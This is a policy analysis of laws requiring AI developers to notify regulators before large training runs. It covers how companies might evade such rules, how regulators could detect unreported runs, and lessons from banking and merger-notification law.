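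If a country required notice only for training on its own soil, officials would have difficulty proving why a developer had moved its training abroad. The developer might have chosen the site for its cheap electricity or to avoid the duty. It would be more suspicious if the developer moved to a more expensive site shortly after the law passed and brought the weights home as soon as training ended. Officials would not need to investigate motives if the rule covered the developer's training wherever it took place.

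### Enforcement across borders

A duty can apply to a foreign company that the regulator has little power to punish. A developer with no office, staff or money in Europe can ignore a fine, and European officials would need help from its home country to collect it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's other main sanction, restricting a model's availability in Europe. Such a restriction matters to a company that sells access online. It has less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, because officials can ask websites to remove the files but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

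Market restrictions can punish a developer for failing to give notice, but they also come too late to give officials the weeks they would have had to prepare for the model. For foreign developers with no European business, the Commission has to depend on information from other governments or from the companies that rent out the chips.

The developer may reply that another country's law forbids it to share the information. A French law of 1968 restricts the disclosure of commercial and technical information for foreign legal proceedings. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. But in 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the French law did not prevent an American court from ordering a company under its jurisdiction to produce evidence. A company that receives such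 an order may have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

Export controls can have a similar effect. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use the model, but the agency still had no access on 1 July, after the US government imposed an export ban. A duty to provide a model for testing is therefore more likely to cause such conflicts than a duty to report that training is about to start. The European notice requires little more than a compute estimate. Belfield's longer list, which includes the computing cluster's location and security, would be more likely to conflict with another country's secrecy rules.

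Governments may not be able to solve this by sharing the reports they receive. The Defense Production Act would have kept information from the proposed American reports confidential unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to national defence. Without an agreement between the two governments, a developer might have had to file separately in Washington and Brussels.

Finally, a developer could move its headquarters. This might escape a rule based on where the developer is headquartered, but it would not escape the AI Act unless the developer also gave up its European customers. Suppose a company earns €20 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. Leaving the European market would cost it €4 billion a year, while the maximum fine for failing to notify is €600 million. The company would hardly leave just to avoid filing a short notice. But it might leave, or delay its European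 releases, to avoid the testing and security duties that come with a model above the threshold. Separating the notice from those duties would give it less reason to conceal its training plans.

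## When does a training run count as planned?

No law in force specifies when a training run counts as planned. The EU's AI Act requires notice when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold, and the European Commission expects developers to work this out before the large pre-training run begins. But a company commits to a large run gradually, over several months, and lawyers could date the plan to any of several points in that period. Depending on the rule and the point the lawyers choose, officials could hear of the same run months before it starts or two weeks before it ends.

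### From the proposal to the first step

The table gives five moments at which a run could count as planned. The times are rough and vary between companies.

| Moment | Record | Time before training starts | How easily the developer could postpone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposal | A memo or slides with a rough model size | Six months or more | Very easily, by discussing the idea without writing it down |
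| Budget approval | Minutes or a signature, with a sum of money | Several months | Fairly easily, by approving one budget for all computing |
| Chip reservation | A rental contract or an entry in an internal schedule | Weeks to months | With difficulty, because training needs the chips |
| Frozen configuration | A file with the model size, dataset and number of steps | Days or weeks | Easily, by leaving one setting open |
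| First training step | Logs with the exact time | None | Only by postponing the training |

Researchers propose far more training runs than a company can pay for. If the duty to notify began with the proposal, companies would send notices about many models that nobody trains, and researchers would be discouraged from writing proposals down.

A budget is a firmer commitment, and officials can estimate how much computation it would buy. At the 2025 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, $30 million would buy about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold. But if a company approves a single computing budget for the whole year, no document ties the money to a particular model.

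Reserving chips is probably the best marker of a planned run, because a developer cannot train without chips and keeping thousands of them free is expensive. The reservation also supplies most of the inputs to the hardware formula. Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Even at 30% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reservation alone suggests that the run will cross the European threshold. If the developer rents the chips, the compute provider has a copy of the contract. The evidence is weaker for a company that owns its data centres or rents them for years at a time. Its only record may be an internal schedule, which managers can change quickly, and it could use the same chips to run models for users instead.

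Once the team freezes the configuration, it can put exact figures into the formula based on parameters and tokens. However, it can leave the amount of data open until the day before the run starts, and often has good technical reasons to do so. The first training step is much harder to dispute, but by then it is too late for officials to prepare in advance.

### The wording of the rules

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" very powerful models to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training. The order set no time limit, so a run planned for two years away counted as much as one planned for next week. The word "demonstrating" left a gap, because a company that had kept its plans private could argue that it had not demonstrated any intent.

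The interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which does not describe a model that is only planned. The sensible reading is that planned computation counted too, since otherwise the order would have required companies to report plans it did not cover. The Commerce Department seems to have read it this way, because its 2024 survey also went to companies that were only planning such models.

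The department's September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register replaced intent with plans for the following six months. Companies would report those plans by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and would have 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions. The proposal did not define "plans". It defined "knowledge" but did not use the word in the paragraphs that create the duty.

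The proposal would also have made it riskier for a company to stay silent about a planned run. After reporting a large run, the company would have had to email the department in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. A developer can justify silence to itself by deciding that its plan is not firm yet, but it would find it harder to tell officials that it has no plan. The requirement would not have covered a company that had never reported a run.

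The European Commission's current text of Article 52 refers to what "becomes known", not to plans or intentions. Read strictly, this requires near certainty, since a developer that sees a 70% chance of crossing the threshold does not know that it will. The Commission's guidelines set a lower standard, under which notice may be due before training ends if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition.

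The Commission bases this reading on the statement in the Act's preamble that training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources" (reproduced in *Recital 112*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission reasons that, because the planning and allocation come before the large run, the estimate should too. This is a reasonable inference, but the preamble refers only to knowledge before the end of training, so a developer could argue in court that it did not have to know any sooner.

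Under a transitional rule in the guidelines, planning was enough to require notice. When the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notice within two weeks even from providers that were still "planning on training" a model with systemic risk for release after that date. The Commission did not specify how advanced the planning had to be.

Under California's SB 53, intent matters only after training has begun, because a frontier developer must at least have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A planned model does not make a company a frontier developer, even if the company has approved the budget, reserved 100,000 chips and set a start date of tomorrow. This may change, because the act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first review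 due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, with the aim of "allowing earlier determinations if possible".

Suppose a developer writes a research proposal on 1 November, approves the budget on 10 January, reserves chips on 1 March and freezes the configuration on 20 April. The training run lasts from 1 May to 29 July and uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and American thresholds. The table shows how the due date for notice changes depending on which event counts as the plan or, in Europe, as the moment of knowledge.

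| Event that counts | Date | Deadline under Article 52 | Deadline under the Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposal | 1 November | 15 November | 15 January |
| Budget approval | 10 January | 24 January | 15 January |
| Chip reservation | 1 March | 15 March | 15 April |
| Frozen configuration | 20 April | 4 May | 15 July |
| First training step | 1 May | 15 May | 15 July |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer should complete its estimate by 30 April, the day before the start, so the notice would be due by 14 May. Small delays matter far more under the American dates. If a plan becomes firm on 16 April instead of 15 April, the deadline falls three months later, and a 90-day run could end before the report arrives. The department could have prevented this by requiring an immediate report of any run due to start before the next quarterly date.

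### When the estimate turns out wrong

Even a developer that wants to comply may not know how much computation a run will take. The European Commission accepts estimates that providers believe to be accurate within 30%. If a developer estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 30% higher, or 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. The same applies to any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3). A developer that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 could also use only 9.8 × 10^24, and would then have given notice of a model below the threshold.

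Small errors can easily put a training run 30% over its forecast. A run of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 23 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the chips reach 45% utilisation and the team trains for another three and a half days, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher utilisation alone would raise the forecast to only 9.0 × 10^24, so the developer has no clear reason to notify until it decides to extend the run. If it decides on day 23, the notice is due by day 37, about ten days after training ends.

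The margin allows for an imprecise estimate but does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer with an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 files nothing, so officials don't see the estimate or its uncertainty. The guidelines call on providers to document their assumptions, and officials could ask for that document later. If the duty depended on the top of the developer's range, officials would hear sooner, but they would also get some notices about models that end up below the threshold.

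Some training runs have no fixed end. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training. If the schedule for reducing the adjustments depends on the run's total length, they have to choose that length at the start. With other schedules, they can keep the adjustments the same size while the model keeps improving and reduce them only once they have decided to stop.

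Suppose a run of this kind uses 10^23 FLOP a day. The developer has reserved chips for 150 days but approved only the first 80, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On day 75, the results look good and it approves another 50 days, raising the forecast to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify by day 89, with 41 days of training left. If it instead approves ten days at a time, the forecast doesn't pass 10^25 FLOP until it approves days 101 to 110. If it does that on day 99, the notice is due by day 113, so a run that stops on day 110 will have ended before the deadline. If training continues to day 130, 17 days will remain.

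Companies often extend expensive projects in short steps, so this pattern is weak evidence of the developer's motive. The reservation is better evidence because chips reserved for 150 days could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials could argue that the developer should therefore have foreseen the crossing before the run began. The developer would answer that it had kept the last 70 days for other work in case the results were poor. To decide whether the crossing was "reasonably likely", a court might look at how often the company had extended similar runs before.

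A test can also become the main run. Suppose a developer starts a test of a new design, planned to last 20 days and use 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The test goes so well that on day 20 the developer decides to continue from the same weights for another 100 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first 20 days count towards the total, but until day 20 nobody called this the large pre-training run or had a reason to estimate its compute. If the developer learned on day 20 that the run would cross the threshold, its notice is due by day 34, when the run will have used 28% of its compute.

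This delay does less harm than repeated extensions, because officials still have 86 days. It becomes a problem if the "test" was the main run all along. The preparations may reveal this, since a team that needs chips for 20 days has little reason to reserve them for 120, or to prepare six times as much data as the test can use.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Article 52 does not specify who must know that the model will cross the threshold. In a large company, the research lead may know the model's size, an infrastructure manager the number of chips, and the finance department the budget. Suppose the research team's configuration file lists 150 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × 1.5 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, but nobody has calculated it.

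The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from American export-control law. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something will happen, according to the wording on Export Law Blog. The current text from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows officials to infer this awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts. The department also uses nearly the same standard in eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, so a notification rule could adopt it without inventing a new test.

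By this standard, a research lead who has both numbers and deliberately avoids multiplying them probably knows enough. The answer is less clear if the team forgot to multiply them, or if different departments hold the two numbers. A writer on Export Law Blog, discussing a case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that the export rules do not settle when a company knows something, or whether each employee's knowledge counts as the company's. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have shifted attention to what a sensible person would have known. Under the current text, awareness is still inferred from disregard and avoidance.

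The European rules probably also cover honest oversights. The preamble refers to what providers are "able to know", and the Act allows fines for negligence. A company about to spend roughly $10 million on a training run has little excuse for skipping a one-line calculation, especially when the Commission's guidelines call for it. Without an estimate, the company would find it harder to show that it had taken care.

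A rule based on plans also has to specify whose plan counts. If any employee's plan were enough, a researcher's slide proposing a run could trigger a notice. If only the board's decision counted, the board could delegate it and the company might never legally have a plan. The most workable choice is the decision of whoever has the authority to assign chips to the run, because it commits the company's resources and leaves a dated record, much as a signed merger agreement does.

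### The developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to want a late trigger. Their plans can change from week to week because an experiment fails, a delivery of chips is late or a rival releases something better. Many notices sent at the budget stage would be wrong about the run's size, its date or whether it would happen. If a company approved budgets for six large runs a year and carried out two, four of its notices would describe models that were never trained. Officials who had reserved testing staff for those models might take the next notice less seriously.

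Inaccurate notices do less harm if developers can easily correct them. The Commerce Department's quarterly reports would have given companies a regular chance to correct them. The notification section of the European guidelines describes no procedure for withdrawing a notice after a developer cancels or shrinks a run. A simple way to withdraw notices would make developers less reluctant to file early.

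The paperwork is a weaker objection. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with its rule, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent an average of about 333 hours, or two months of one person's work. Belfield argues that companies already know when, where and how they will conduct a frontier run, and that documenting it would cost a small fraction of the run. This is convincing for the last weeks before training, but less so for the budget stage, when the company may not know these things yet.

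Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern. Belfield accepts that disclosing a run's dates and expected compute could help rivals work out a model's release date, performance and cost, and that they might change their own schedules to get ahead. Giving the most sensitive details only to governments would address this, and the AI Act already requires the Commission to keep such information confidential.

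Confidentiality rules do not prevent theft, however. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should store it. An office that holds every leading developer's training plans would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and early notices would give them more time to use what they stole. The short first notice that Erben and colleagues propose would reduce this risk. Officials would need only the expected compute and starting month to reserve testing staff. Developers could supply the computing cluster's location and security arrangements shortly before the run begins.

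## Could a regulator discover a run that was never notified?

A regulator could probably discover a very large run in a commercial data centre if compute providers had to report their biggest customers. Neither the EU nor the United States requires this, so officials depend mainly on developers' answers, employees' reports and outside observation. They are least likely to notice a run just above the EU's threshold, or one in a data centre that the developer owns.

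Erben and colleagues treat understated compute and undeclared models as separate problems. If a developer understates its compute, officials have a figure to check and a company to question. If a developer declares nothing, officials must first find out which companies had enough chips for a notifiable run, and then what those companies did with them.

### Checking a declared figure

Officials can compare the developer's model-based and hardware-based estimates, and add a third based on the electricity the training used. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. A developer could therefore under-report a run just above the threshold without failing this test. If it used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, the figures would differ by a factor of only 1.7. The comparison also relies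 on the developer's own information, so it cannot detect false figures that are consistent with each other.

A compute provider's records are better evidence because they come from another company. To send a bill, the provider must know how many chips a customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues conclude that billing and basic technical data are probably enough to recognise large-scale training and estimate its compute. Without access to the developer's code, the provider cannot tell what data the developer used or which safety tests it ran.

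Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments' help to demand these records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their compute providers for usage data and submit it as proof. This would help detect understated figures, but not runs by a developer that files nothing.

### What outsiders can see

A regulator could start looking for an undeclared run by tracking chips. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and governments could require sellers to report large sales. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. It helps that most existing AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that some owners announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s, but smuggled chips may leave no sales records.

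Large clusters are also hard to hide because of the electricity they use. A 100-day run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster draws about 40 megawatts, enough for some 32,000 households. Grid operators know about loads of that size, and satellite images show the buildings. Outside observation is much less likely to reveal a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which over the same period needs only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, an unremarkable load for a data centre.

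Even when officials find a cluster, they cannot tell from its power supply whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Erben and colleagues would reserve satellite and energy monitoring as a last resort for companies that officials suspect of persistent false reporting.

Officials can also estimate a finished model's training compute from its benchmark scores by applying scaling laws in reverse. This estimate is very rough because algorithms keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. By those estimates, a model that matches last year's 2 × 10^25 FLOP model could have taken anywhere from 3 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the European threshold. A high score gives officials a reason to ask questions, but it proves little, and they see it only after training has ended.

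### Screening customers' computing jobs

Seferis and Fist make the most detailed proposal for finding undeclared training. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training;
- these companies record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data;
- they verify their customers' identities;
- they report large jobs to one another or to a central authority, if necessary with code numbers in place of names;
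- a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a slower one would fall behind its rivals.

The cloud company first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs at 10^24 FLOP. The lower level is needed because a developer may have split one effort into many jobs, and a hundred jobs of 10^24 FLOP add up to the legal threshold.

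The next step is to add up each customer's possible training jobs. The method combines jobs that follow one another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and finally both kinds together. It flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s.

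The speed limit gives the earlier warning. In the example of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP split into three 40-day stages, the total does not pass 10^26 until day 100, but the chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second from the first day, eleven times the limit. The method also includes jobs that a customer has booked but not started, so officials could ask about the run before it begins.

The drawback is false alarms. Thomson Reuters' 368 chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in three weeks at peak speed, so its project to adapt a model for legal work would have counted as possible training. That alone would not have led to an inspection, but a company that used 2,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions would exceed the speed limit and qualify for an inspection. Many more companies can afford 2,000 chips than can afford frontier training, which weakens Seferis and Fist's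 case for tolerating false alarms.

A customer might also try to make training look like some other kind of work. Seferis and Fist argue that the job would still exceed the limits, because a disguise can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. This is convincing for the first screening, but an inspector would then have to distinguish the disguised job from the many jobs of the same size that really are other work.

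### How far the screening method can be trusted

Seferis and Fist base their argument on assumptions and have not tested the method on real customers. They note that the public records of cloud jobs, which other researchers have used to test automatic classification, do not represent frontier training. They also leave others to set several of the limits.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Far more than ten companies can probably supply the 2,900 chips needed to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so the first assumption fits the higher American threshold better. Sharing reports is a bigger obstacle, since no authority currently collects them. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly, and that parallel splitting would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information.

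The method also adds up jobs by customer, so three sister companies count as three separate customers unless the identity checks cover ownership. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute providers could record a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Seferis and Fist admit that the method fails in one case, when parts of a model train in parallel with almost no communication between them. Standard parallel training of an 810-gigabyte model exchanges about 800 petabytes over a million steps. Even a 500-fold cut leaves 1.6 petabytes, which they expect a cloud company to notice. If the parts exchange almost nothing until the developer merges them, officials have no traffic to connect them. Each part might still exceed the speed limit, unless the developer could divide the work into many small parts.

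### Developers that own their data centres

The method relies on a cloud company to report on its customer, so it does not work as written for companies such as Google and Meta, which have their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would therefore define compute providers to include the part of an AI company that runs its data centres, so that the company could not avoid record-keeping by calling the work internal. The company would still be reporting on itself, however, and Erben and colleagues accept that providers' data may be less valuable in such cases, or when the developer and the provider have close ties.

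Officials could check a company's records against chip sales and electricity use, but a company with a large cluster can hide an undeclared run among its ordinary work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8% of that, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1%, too little to stand out in the annual electricity bill.

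Chips that securely record their own work would provide stronger evidence, because inspectors could read the logs without relying on the owner. Erben and colleagues report that the technology is not yet available and that using it everywhere would require governments, chipmakers and developers to cooperate. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on the company's job schedules and interviews with its staff.

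### Small clusters in many places

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a determined and wealthy developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, although at a higher cost. It also recommends several countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
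| Chip registry | Owners report when they acquire, transfer or scrap chips; new chips could also confirm their location | Most chips already in use cannot confirm their location |
| Registration by memory | Owners register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow | It makes hidden training more expensive but not impossible |
| Short-notice inspections | Officials visit a suspected site, as American and Russian inspectors did under a nuclear arms treaty | Officials need a suspicion and a right of entry |
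| Financial investigation | Investigators trace spending on chips, buildings and staff | It is less useful against foreign governments |
| Whistleblower rewards | Informants receive a share of any penalty | One country's programme has little reach abroad |

Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic largely ineffective. This casts doubt on how well Seferis and Fist's method could link jobs at different sites, although a cloud company knows more about its customers' machines than an internet provider does.

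The registration rules come from proposals for a treaty that would ban large training runs, and they would be excessive for a duty to file a short notice. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, yet every university or company with a slightly larger cluster would have to register. Barnett acknowledges that tracking becomes more difficult and intrusive as the size limit falls. A developer is also unlikely to pay much more for training just to avoid a notice. A registry would be easier to justify if a government imposed a ban or very expensive safety duties.

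### Reports from employees

Many people work on a large training run, and any of them could tell the authorities about it. The EU opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI developers among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can stay anonymous while submitting documents and answering officials' questions through a secure inbox.

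Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026. That protection may still offer little to an engineer in San Francisco with an American employer. It is also unclear whether a compute provider's staff can use the tool, because it is for people with a professional connection to the developer. A technician who maintains the developer's rented chips might qualify as a contractor. Erben and colleagues propose explicitly protecting compute providers' employees.

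An engineer may know about a training run but not whether the company's lawyers have filed a notice for it. The engineer cannot check, because the Commission keeps notices confidential. Developers could solve this by telling the staff on each large run when they filed the notice, and a law could require them to.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But starting a run without telling the state is not a violation. To be protected, an employee who reported the run for that reason alone would have to show that it was dangerous.

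American law also offers a model for rewarding informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, according to Rahman. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export controls. Rahman proposes another reward programme for reporting unauthorised training. The EU protects informants but does not pay them. If it paid the American percentages on a fine of €600 million, the informant would receive between €60 million and €180 million, which might persuade someone to risk their career in the industry.

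### What the AI Office can do now

The European AI Office can ask developers directly about their training runs. Officials may request any information they need to assess whether a model's provider complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. They could ask every company with a model on the European market to list its finished, current and planned runs above 10^25 FLOP. A company that had failed to notify a run would have to admit it or give a false answer, and false answers are punishable. A developer might object that the request is too broad, since officials must state its purpose.

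Article 91 does not give officials a similar power over compute providers. Some cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, also develop models, but officials can ask them only about their own compliance, not about their customers' training. Extending the article to compute providers would give the AI Office its first independent source of usage records, at least for data centres in Europe.

The Office's power to test models is less useful for finding undeclared runs, because officials must already know which model they want to test. They can then demand access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts can also alert officials to a model they may have missed. These alerts are meant to supplement the Office's own monitoring, according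 to the part of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*. The experts may well recognise an unusually capable model once it is public, but they have no special access to training still under way.

The responsible unit is small for this work. It had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 by late September, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office's first formal requests went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person for each. Christoph cites a recommendation to increase the number to at least 160 by 2030. The present team can read notices and question known developers, but it could hardly examine usage records from dozens of compute providers without an automated method like Seferis and Fist's.

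### Detection or definition?

Many gaps in notification rules do not depend on secrecy. If a downstream company adds 30% to another company's model and publishes the result, officials can learn the facts by reading the announcement or asking the two companies. They still receive no notice because the rule does not clearly require one, and more inspectors would not change that.

| Case | Can officials learn the facts? | What would close the gap |
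|---|---|---|
| One effort in several runs, under a rule that counts each run | Yes, from the developer's records | A definition that adds up the runs |
| A second company takes a model over the threshold | Usually, by asking both companies | A definition of who must notify |
| A developer delays calling a run "planned" | Often, from budgets and chip reservations | A clear date, and access to internal records |
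| Sister companies train one model in stages | Only if officials know who owns and directs them | A definition that includes affiliates, and ownership checks |
| A developer slightly understates its compute | With difficulty | Independent usage records |
| An undeclared run on rented chips | Probably, if the provider reports it | Reporting by compute providers, including foreign ones |
| An undeclared run in the developer's own data centre | Mainly from employees or an inspection | Whistleblower protection and inspections |
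| Undeclared training on many small clusters | With great difficulty | Chip tracking and financial investigation |

The definitions should come first, because they also make detection easier. If a company's lawyers can plausibly argue that it owed no notice, employees cannot report a breach and officials cannot fine the company for one. With clear definitions, compute providers would also know which jobs and related customers to add together before reporting.

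## How do older notification laws deal with the same moves?

American banking and merger law both add together some of the parts of a divided transaction. Banking law also makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid a report, while merger law disregards arrangements made to avoid giving notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, instead made its deadline for notice earlier, in some cases by years. Under European rules on military exercises, a government can stay below the notification thresholds by dividing an exercise, and nobody has managed to close that gap.

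### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer who wants to deposit $18,000 without a report might split it into two $9,000 deposits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule, the bank must treat the two deposits as one if it knows that they come from the same person on the same business day, even at different branches. But the customer can avoid this rule by making the second deposit the next day, or at another bank that doesn't know about the first.

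Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, several appeals courts had not treated it as a crime, which hampered prosecutions of people who laundered drug money this way. The law banned "structuring" a transaction to evade the bank's report. A customer who does this commits the offence even though the bank must file the report, and even if the money was honestly earned.

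In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what a customer who splits up cash transactions to avoid a report must know to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 after an evening of blackjack and returned with $100,000 in cash. The staff explained that they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, and lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt.

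Ratzlaf admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports, but the Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only people who violated it "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that splitting is "not inevitably nefarious", because a shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and other people might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that anyone who splits deposits to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates cash transactions, and so has had fair warning.

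The Justice Department had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Eight months after the decision, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer meant to evade a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the Court's stricter reading may still apply to other offences that use the word "willful". A legislature that punished "wilful" avoidance of AI notices could therefore face the same difficulty.

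People who split their deposits could also lose the money. The 1986 act that created the offence let the government confiscate the money in a civil case without proving wilfulness, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted. Tax investigators seized money from small businesses that had split their deposits but committed no other crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that 91% of a sample of these cases involved money from legal sources. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

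Cash reporting resembles AI notification most closely if compute providers have to report their largest customers. A provider would then be like the bank, and a developer that rented chips from three providers would be like Ratzlaf. Each provider could count only the compute it supplied, so an authority that received all the reports would have to add up the developer's total.

Cash reporting otherwise differs from pre-training notification in two ways. The amount of cash in a transaction is easy to agree on, but lawyers can dispute which computing operations count towards a model's total. American banks also file roughly 20 million cash reports a year, so officials cannot question every customer and have to rely on the threat of prison. They can question every developer of very large models directly, because there are at most a few dozen.

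### Splitting and disguising mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and the seller in a large purchase of shares or assets must both notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, normally 30 days, before completing the deal. The basic threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

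A buyer gains little by purchasing shares in stages, because earlier shares count toward the total for as long as the buyer holds them. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmittal Rules*, a company that buys $120 million of another's shares and wants $120 million more later in the year must report a total of $240 million. For assets such as factories, the FTC's rules count only earlier purchases from the same seller within the 180 days before the new agreement. Training compute is more like shares, because early training stays in the weights for as long as the developer builds on them.

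The merger rules also have an anti-avoidance clause, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires officials to disregard any arrangement made to avoid the duty and to apply the law to the "substance of the transaction". In one of its examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware shops sells four shops a day for five days, under five contracts worth $12 million each. Each contract is below the example's $50 million threshold, but because the purpose appears to be avoidance, the law treats them as a single sale of $60 million, and both parties must notify.

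The complaint in *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (Federal Register, 2019) describes a more elaborate attempt. After an accounting scandal, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical equipment subsidiary by 31 March 2016, too soon to complete the waiting period. The companies had their lawyers set up a shell company, which bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for about $900. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to buy ordinary shares. Canon later gave notice, waited, and exercised the options for about one dollar. The government argued that Canon had been the real owner since March, because it would gain or lose if the subsidiary's value changed, while the shell company risked nothing.

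The companies settled for $2.5 million each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million*. Hogan Lovells' *"Devices for avoidance" don't avoid HSR penalties* (2019) explains that officials often penalise only the buyer, but also fined Toshiba because of the parties' intent. Jones Day's *Transaction "Designed" to Evade Merger Control Leads to U.S. and EU Penalties* (2019) put Canon's total at more than $34 million, including penalties in the EU and China. That is about 0.6% of the purchase price. Canon kept the business and Toshiba met its deadline, so a company in the same position might decide the fines were worth paying.

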